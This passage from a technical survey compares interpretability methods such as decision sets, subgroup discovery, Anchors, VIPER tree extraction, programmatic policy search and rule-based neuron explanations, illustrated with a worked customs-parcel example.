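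Kohler and colleagues measured the running time and size of about 40,000 policies, which they had made by distilling neural networks into decision trees, linear formulas and smaller networks. Trees ran faster than small networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the size measure counts every branch of the tree. This fits earlier findings from studies with people, though Kohler and colleagues did not test any people themselves. Their measures reflect the amount of calculation but don't account for meaning. A variable called `hotel_price` takes up more bytes than `s[0]`, so the clearer program would score as less readable on size.

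Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, measure something closer to prediction. One language model explains a program in words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score is the average similarity in behaviour between the n original programs and the rebuilt ones:

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, rebuilt(explained(π)))

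where B is 1 for identical behaviour and 0 for the most dissimilar. A high score means that the program's behaviour can survive translation into words and back. The explaining model has to work under constraints, and without them it could simply recite the code line by line. The test also starts from the program, so it can't detect a program that misdescribes the policy behind it.

Automatic measures are useful for comparing many versions of a program. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify tree policies one edit at a time. After each edit they run the policy again, measure its return and several proxies for readability, and keep the edit only if a statistical test shows that performance has not fallen by more than a set margin. This test suits a policy that someone wants to use, but for a description of someone else's behaviour,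 it would have to check fidelity to that behaviour instead.

Such measures can also give scores very different from readers' ratings. *Back to the Future* (2026) shows a piece of code that all five developers who rated it scored 1 out of 5, the minimum. Four established readability models placed the same code between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of their predictions for 1,100 samples. One example can't show how often this happens. But a search that rewards programs for a high automatic score will favour programs that the measure overrates, so people should read at least the final candidates.

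## Choosing among rule-based and programmatic methods

Logical Program Policies and AI-Interpret both look for one formula that matches what a policy does. Other methods produce similar-looking rules, trees and programs for other purposes, such as explaining a single prediction, replacing a neural network or describing one part of it. A method's objective determines what it leaves out, so the objective is a better guide to choosing a method than the form of its output.

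### Rules that cover cases

A *decision set* is a collection of if-then rules that can be read in any order. In the more familiar *decision list*, "else if" joins the rules, so each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) developed a way to learn short, readable decision sets from records with known outcomes, such as patients and their diagnoses.

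Their algorithm picks rules from a long list of candidates to maximise a weighted sum of seven scores. One score favours fewer rules and another favours shorter ones. Two penalise overlap, one between rules with the same outcome and the other between rules with different outcomes. The other three reward having a rule for every outcome, covering few cases wrongly and covering many correctly.

For the customs officer's 100 parcels, a decision set might contain three rules:

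- from abroad, without invoice: inspect (right for 45 of 50 parcels)
- domestic: let through (right for 18 of 20)
- from abroad, with invoice, light: let through (right for 14 of 20)

No parcel fits two rules, and the ten heavy foreign parcels with an invoice fit none. Those ten get a default outcome, which here is inspection, the more common outcome. This is right for seven of them. The rule set agrees with the officer on 84 parcels, the most possible for any rule built from these three predicates.

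Two obvious rules could cover the last ten parcels. "Heavy: inspect" is short but overlaps with the first rule on 20 parcels. "From abroad, with invoice, heavy: inspect" has no overlap but needs three conditions. If all seven weights are equal, adding the short rule lowers the total by 18 points, while adding the long one leaves it unchanged. These figures ignore each rule's overlap with itself, which the printed formula includes, presumably by mistake. All three versions make the same predictions, so the weights affect only how the description reads.

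Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a search that guarantees about two-fifths of the highest possible score on average. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the score subtracts each penalty from a large constant to avoid going negative. With equal weights and 50 candidate conditions, an empty set of rules for the parcels would earn more than 99.9% of the maximum.

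On the records of 150,743 patients with six diseases, the search produced a set of 12 rules averaging 3.2 conditions each, and 13% of patients fitted none of them. A competing method produced a decision list of 11 rules, none of which predicted either of two rare blood cancers. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave 47 students either the set or the list and asked them to describe the patients with a particular disease. With the set, 81% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 17% for the list. Students often forgot that a rule in a list applies only when no earlier rule does.

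Those students understood the rules, but the rules predicted disease poorly. The decision set scored 61.2 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A random forest, which combines 50 decision trees, scored only 63.9, so most of the weakness comes from the data. Without the two scores that reward brevity, the decision set reached 63.6, but its rules were twice as long.

A decision set learned this way describes the outcomes in a record. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to describe another model, fitting decision sets to that model's predictions and optimising fidelity as well as readability. The original search was slow, and *PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr) later provided an implementation that is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

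### Unusual groups

Subgroup discovery has a more modest aim. It looks for groups of cases in which something is unusually common or rare, and doesn't try to account for the rest. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains that its quality measures generally combine a group's size with its difference from the average. For a yes-or-no behaviour, a common form is

quality = sizeᵃ × (rate in the group − overall rate)

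where size is the group's share of all cases. With a = 1, this is *weighted relative accuracy*, which *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes as a trade-off between how general a rule is and how accurate it is. *What makes my queries slow?* (2021), which uses subgroup discovery to find slow database queries, warns that this version often overrates large groups that are barely unusual. Many methods therefore use the square root of the size (a = ½).

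The officer inspected 60% of all parcels, so the measures work out as follows.

| Group | Share of parcels | Inspected | Quality, a = 1 | Quality, a = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From abroad | 0.80 | 72.5% | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| From abroad, without invoice | 0.50 | 90% | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| From abroad, without invoice, heavy | 0.20 | 100% | 0.080 | 0.179 |

The middle group ranks first either way, but the other two swap ranks. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) avoids fixing the trade-off in advance. Its algorithm finds groups that respond unusually well to a treatment and describes them in disjunctive normal form. It varies the weight on group size to produce a frontier of rules, none of which is better than another on every criterion. All three groups in the table would be on such a frontier, since each larger group has a lower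 inspection rate.

Small groups are risky because their rates vary a lot by chance. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) simulated an unusual group that made up 8% of the data and an ordinary one that made up 15%. It ranked them by size times Kullback–Leibler divergence from the overall distribution, which is zero only for an exact match. A sample from an ordinary group never matches exactly, and its larger size magnifies the difference. With 30 cases from the unusual group, the ordinary group ranked higher more than 20% of the time. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) guards against such errors by comparing its groups with those found in shuffled data.

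Subgroup discovery can also show where an existing description fails. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) looks for groups of cases in which a model performs unusually well or badly, and the same approach works for a rule. "Inspect if from abroad, without invoice" makes 20 errors on the 100 parcels. Thirteen are among the 30 foreign parcels with an invoice, and seven of those 13 are among the ten heavy parcels in that group. The group of 30 scores higher with a = 1 (0.070 against 0.050), but the heavy ten score higher with a = ½ (0.158 against 0.128). The heavy ten are more useful for repairing the rule, because inspecting all heavy foreign parcels as well would remove seven errors and add only three.

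### A rule for one decision

When the goal is only to explain one particular prediction, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a rule that is true of the case and nearly always leads to the same prediction, even if the rest of the case changes. For example, when a model classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

The method looks for the rule A with the widest coverage that satisfies

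P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the required precision, here 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong about it, here 0.05. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates. To estimate a candidate's precision, it holds the rule's conditions fixed, changes the rest of the case at random and asks the model for new predictions. It spends most of these queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart.

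Lowering the threshold can change the reason a reader takes away for the same decision. Suppose the officer inspected a heavy foreign parcel without an invoice. At a threshold of 0.95, the widest rule in the record is "heavy, without invoice", which is right for 20 of 20 parcels. At 0.90, it is "from abroad, without invoice", which is right for 45 of 50.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three data sets with three models each. When an anchor applied to a new case, it gave the right prediction 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average, but the average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases. A well-chosen collection covers much more. For one model whose average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, ten selected anchors together covered about half.

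They also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, and to answer "I don't know" if they weren't confident. They compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by giving each feature a weight. For a model that predicts people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68% for LIME. But they made a prediction in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for LIME. After a second explanation, accuracy on this data set was about the same (87% for anchors and 90% for LIME). On another data set, both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation, but after two the anchor group was much more accurate (96% against 73%).

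Even a narrow anchor can reveal a serious fault in a model. One anchor for a model that predicted re-arrest included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

Anchors are least informative near a model's decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. The anchor for a person with a predicted 57% chance of a high income listed nine of the twelve available features. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that the method must divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that its sampling takes a lot of computation.

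The bigger obstacle for human decisions is that nobody can ask a customs officer about thousands of invented parcels. An anchor may not exist either. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a rule that lists every feature of the case is a valid but useless anchor. But the officer inspected 6 of 20 light foreign parcels with an invoice, and no rule in the vocabulary can explain any of those six inspections with 95% precision.

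### Trees that replace a network

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree. Their aim was a policy whose safety they could prove, which is very hard with a large network. The method works in rounds:

1. The network plays, and the computer records each state and the network's action.
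2. A standard learner fits a tree to the record.
3. The tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches.
4. These pairs join the record, the learner fits a new tree, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. An older algorithm, DAGGER, already did this. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

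w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return after taking action a first. The weight is therefore the estimated return lost by taking the worst possible action, and the learner is trained more often on states with a high weight.

In Mouselab, the worst action at the start is to stop, which would lower an otherwise optimal player's score by about 40 points. Once a 48 is in view, the worst action is a needless click, which lowers the score by at most 1 point. VIPER would therefore give the opening state at least 40 times the weight of a state in which the player should stop. A small tree might get the opening right but describe the stopping rule badly, even though the stopping rule is half of what a reader would want to know.

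VIPER's weights make trees smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues then tested a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. It played perfectly in 50 trial games, but they used a program that checks logical formulas to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. They added one node to correct this and proved that the new tree never loses, given a minimum ball speed. Each check took about five seconds. The proof covers only the tree. The original network did not make that mistake, but they had no way of knowing whether it made others.

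A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to follow. A binary tree with 769 nodes contains 384 tests, many more than anyone could keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, arguing that people cannot work through deep trees to explain an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best for their size, which suggests some of the complexity is unnecessary.

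### Why return suits replacement better than description

Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with higher fidelity can be a far worse replacement. Their example amounts to a long corridor with the player in the middle. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 300 points, and the right end has a prize of just over 299. The optimal player walks left and takes the door. A player who always goes left matches the optimal player at every step except the door, walks past it and earns nothing. A player who always goes right differs from the optimal player at every step but the last, yet earns over 299 points.

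"Always go right" is the better replacement for the optimal player, but it describes that player poorly because it gets nearly every decision wrong. "Always go left" is wrong about only one decision, but that decision matters most, so a good description would report the exception separately.

A search for high return also doesn't reward a program for reproducing the original's mistakes or harmless habits, which a description should include. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive in a racing simulator and then searched for a short program to replace it.

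Their search needs a *sketch*, a template that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves parts of it blank. For driving, the sketch allows a program to switch between several controllers of a standard type, which correct an error according to its present size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The search has to fill in the numbers and the conditions for switching. It repeatedly looks at programs similar to the current one and picks the closest to the network, as measured by

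distance = Σₕ ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

where h is a recorded history of sensor readings. Then the new program drives a lap, the network supplies its own actions for the situations that came up, and these join the record. The search stops when the reward no longer improves, so imitation guides the search but reward has the final say.

The program completed a lap of the easier track in 61.56 seconds, and the network took 54.27. When Verma and colleagues searched without the network, the best program took 127 seconds. Without the sketch, or without the new situations from the program's own laps, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

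The part of the program that controls acceleration uses only two of 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. A version of the search that allowed no conditions produced a program that was only 0.04 seconds slower on this track, so the distinction matters less here than a reader would naturally think. On the harder track, the difference was about six seconds in a 159-second lap.

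The program and the network also drive differently. On the easier track, the network's steering varied more than four times as much as the program's. On four tracks that neither had driven before, the program finished every race and the network crashed in every one. These results are a strong argument for using the program, but they also show that it is a bad description of the network, since anyone who relied on it would have expected the network to finish too.

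*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) also combines small changes to a program with new data from the program's own behaviour. It found simple programs for swinging up a pendulum that did almost as well as the policies they imitated.

### Programs for games in 2026

In 2018 a person had to write the sketch. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, use a language model instead. They use one restricted language for all 14 of their games, which include chases, mazes and football. The language model writes a sketch, which is a program with a hole in it, and an exhaustive search tries every expression up to a set size that could fill the hole. The model then revises the rest of the program based on the scores.

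Gumin and colleagues ban dozens of redundant patterns to keep the search manageable. For example, the search skips "not not A" because it means the same as "A". Banning a small expression also eliminates every larger expression that contains it.

Each method had 20 minutes per game. The scores are relative to exhaustive search alone.

| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
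| Language model alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search alone | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Both together | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

The language model alone did worst, often because it settled on one idea too early. In one game, a mouse presses a button to produce cheese and scores by collecting it. Exhaustive search found that the mouse should fill the map with cheese before collecting any, a strategy the language model missed.

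These programs have no fidelity score because there is no earlier policy for them to match. The program is the policy, so a designer can read it and change a line, but the policy can only do what the language allows. In a game where pressing a button quickly earns points, a neural network scored 157 and the best program scored 24, because programs in this language can't press the button as often. In dodgeball, however, exhaustive search found a program that scored 12, while the network scored 0.

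Games can also supply behaviour to describe. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, used the rule learner Popper on 1,297 moves by beginners at chess. (They posted the paper in 2026, but its text cites nothing later than 2023.) Each learned rule suggests moves in the positions where it applies. They measure a rule's coverage, meaning the share of positions where it applies, and its *divergence*:

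divergence = average over those positions of Σ_b σ(b | s) × d(s, a, b)

Here a is the beginner's move in position s, σ(b | s) is the probability the rule gives move b, and d is the distance between the two moves according to a chess engine. With Stockfish as the engine, the rules' moves were closer to the beginners' moves than random legal moves were. Beating random moves is a weak test. The measure is also a problem for description if the engine treats two moves of equal strength as close, because a rule can then score well by playing as badly as a beginner without making the same choices.

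In the same paper, Krishnan and colleagues search for programs that control a simple robot, and there they score each program only by its reward. Their method tried between 28 and 63 programs per task, while an earlier method tried hundreds or thousands. However, this comparison leaves out the 50,000 programs they first used to train their method.

### Rules about parts of a network

All the methods so far describe choices or predictions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied logical formulas to single neurons inside a network. In their work on images, they counted a neuron as active wherever its activity was in its top 0.5%. They then searched for a combination of labelled concepts, such as "water OR river", that covers the same parts of the images. The score is *intersection over union*:

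IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

N is the area where the neuron is active, and C is the area where the formula is true. Intersection over union (IoU) combines precision and coverage, since 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/coverage − 1. The parcel rule "from abroad, without invoice" has a precision of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.75, so its IoU would be 0.69.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single concept per neuron to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron that had seemed to detect bullrings responded to sports fields in general. The average is still low. If the formula and the neuron covered areas of equal size, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of each area overlapped. Part of the increase is also automatic, because a search that allows ten concepts can always return the best single one. The threshold leaves out everything the neuron does at lower levels of activity.

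Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use *attention* to bring information from earlier words into the processing of later ones. Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for features of this process in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. A feature here is a recurring pattern in the output of an attention layer. Researchers usually interpret one by looking at texts that activate it strongly. Friedman and colleagues instead derive rules from the network's own computations, and distinguish three kinds:

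- A skip-gram rule links an earlier word and a current word to an output. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule describes a word that prevents this, such as "Montreal".
- A counting rule depends on how often a word has appeared.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, and more than a quarter of first-layer features involved absence rules. Absence rules are easy to miss in examples, because texts that activate a feature don't contain the word that would have switched it off. The Mouselab record without stopping decisions had the same problem, because nothing in it showed that a 48 mattered.

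A hundred rules for one feature is a lot to read, and a layer has many features. Describing a component also doesn't by itself explain a decision. A neuron may respond to sports fields but hardly influence the network's answer, so a claim about behaviour would also require intervening on the neuron.

### Choosing for a particular need

An anchor is a good first choice for explaining one decision by a model, provided that querying the model takes little time or compute and the random changes produce realistic cases. More than one precision threshold is worth trying. For one decision by a person, the best substitute is a set of similar recorded cases, followed by a few new cases in which one feature changes at a time.

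*One recurrent behaviour* calls for subgroup discovery if the researcher doesn't yet know when it occurs. If a machine's controller can answer queries, the method of Hayes and Shah can then state the exact conditions. Some behaviour needs a longer program. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) searched for programs that recognise when an animal in a video is sniffing. A depth-2 program was simple but inaccurate, while a depth-8 program did about as well as a neural network but was harder to interpret.

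For *a whole policy*, the choice depends on how the result will be used. VIPER suits someone who wants to run the tree in place of the network and prove properties of it. A program sketch suits someone who already knows roughly what a good controller looks like, and direct search is simpler when there is a reward but no policy worth copying. If the goal is to understand the existing policy, fidelity or likelihood is a better objective. Logical Program Policies works for this when the policy is simple enough to fit in one formula. AI-Interpret works for more complex policies, as long as the report includes what it dropped. VIPER's data collection can still help, because it records what the original policy would do in states that the description leads to.

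With a *mixed population*, the analyst has to group whole rounds or whole people by strategy, as in the Mouselab studies, before fitting rules. The rules in a decision set can't be read as separate strategies, because they divide up cases, and one person's decisions may fall under all of them. If the record includes facts about the people, subgroup discovery can then show whether a strategy is more common among, say, experienced players.

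To describe *an internal component*, a formula over labelled concepts suits image networks, and rules about words suit language models. Anyone using either method should report how much of the component's activity the formula or rules account for.

Language models can now write candidates for most of these purposes, but someone still has to decide whether to score them by fidelity, return or overlap.

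| Method | What it describes | Language | What it optimises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Program Policies, AI-Interpret | A policy's recorded choices | AND, OR and NOT over a fixed set of predicates | Fit and simplicity; AI-Interpret also requires a minimum return | Behaviour the predicates can't express |
| Decision sets | Outcomes in a record, or a model's predictions | Unordered if-then rules | Weighted sum of accuracy, coverage, brevity and little overlap | Cases that fit no rule, which get a default |
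| Subgroup discovery | Groups where a behaviour is unusually common or rare | Usually conditions joined by AND | Size times difference from the average | Everything outside the groups it reports |
| Anchors | One prediction and similar cases | Conditions joined by AND | Coverage, above a precision threshold | The model's behaviour where the rule doesn't apply |
| VIPER | A tree that replaces a network | Decision tree over numerical features | Agreement, weighted by the cost of a mistake | Choices that hardly affect return |
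| Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning | A program that replaces a network | Programs that fit a sketch | Return, with imitation as a guide | Differences from the network that don't lower return |
| Program search for games | A new policy | Restricted language for movement and sensing | Return | Any link to how people or networks play |
| Compositional explanations | One neuron's strongest activity | AND, OR and NOT over labelled concepts | Intersection over union | Weaker activity and the neuron's effect on decisions |
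| Rules for attention features | One feature of an attention layer | Patterns of present, absent or repeated words | Match with the feature's activity | Other parts of the network |
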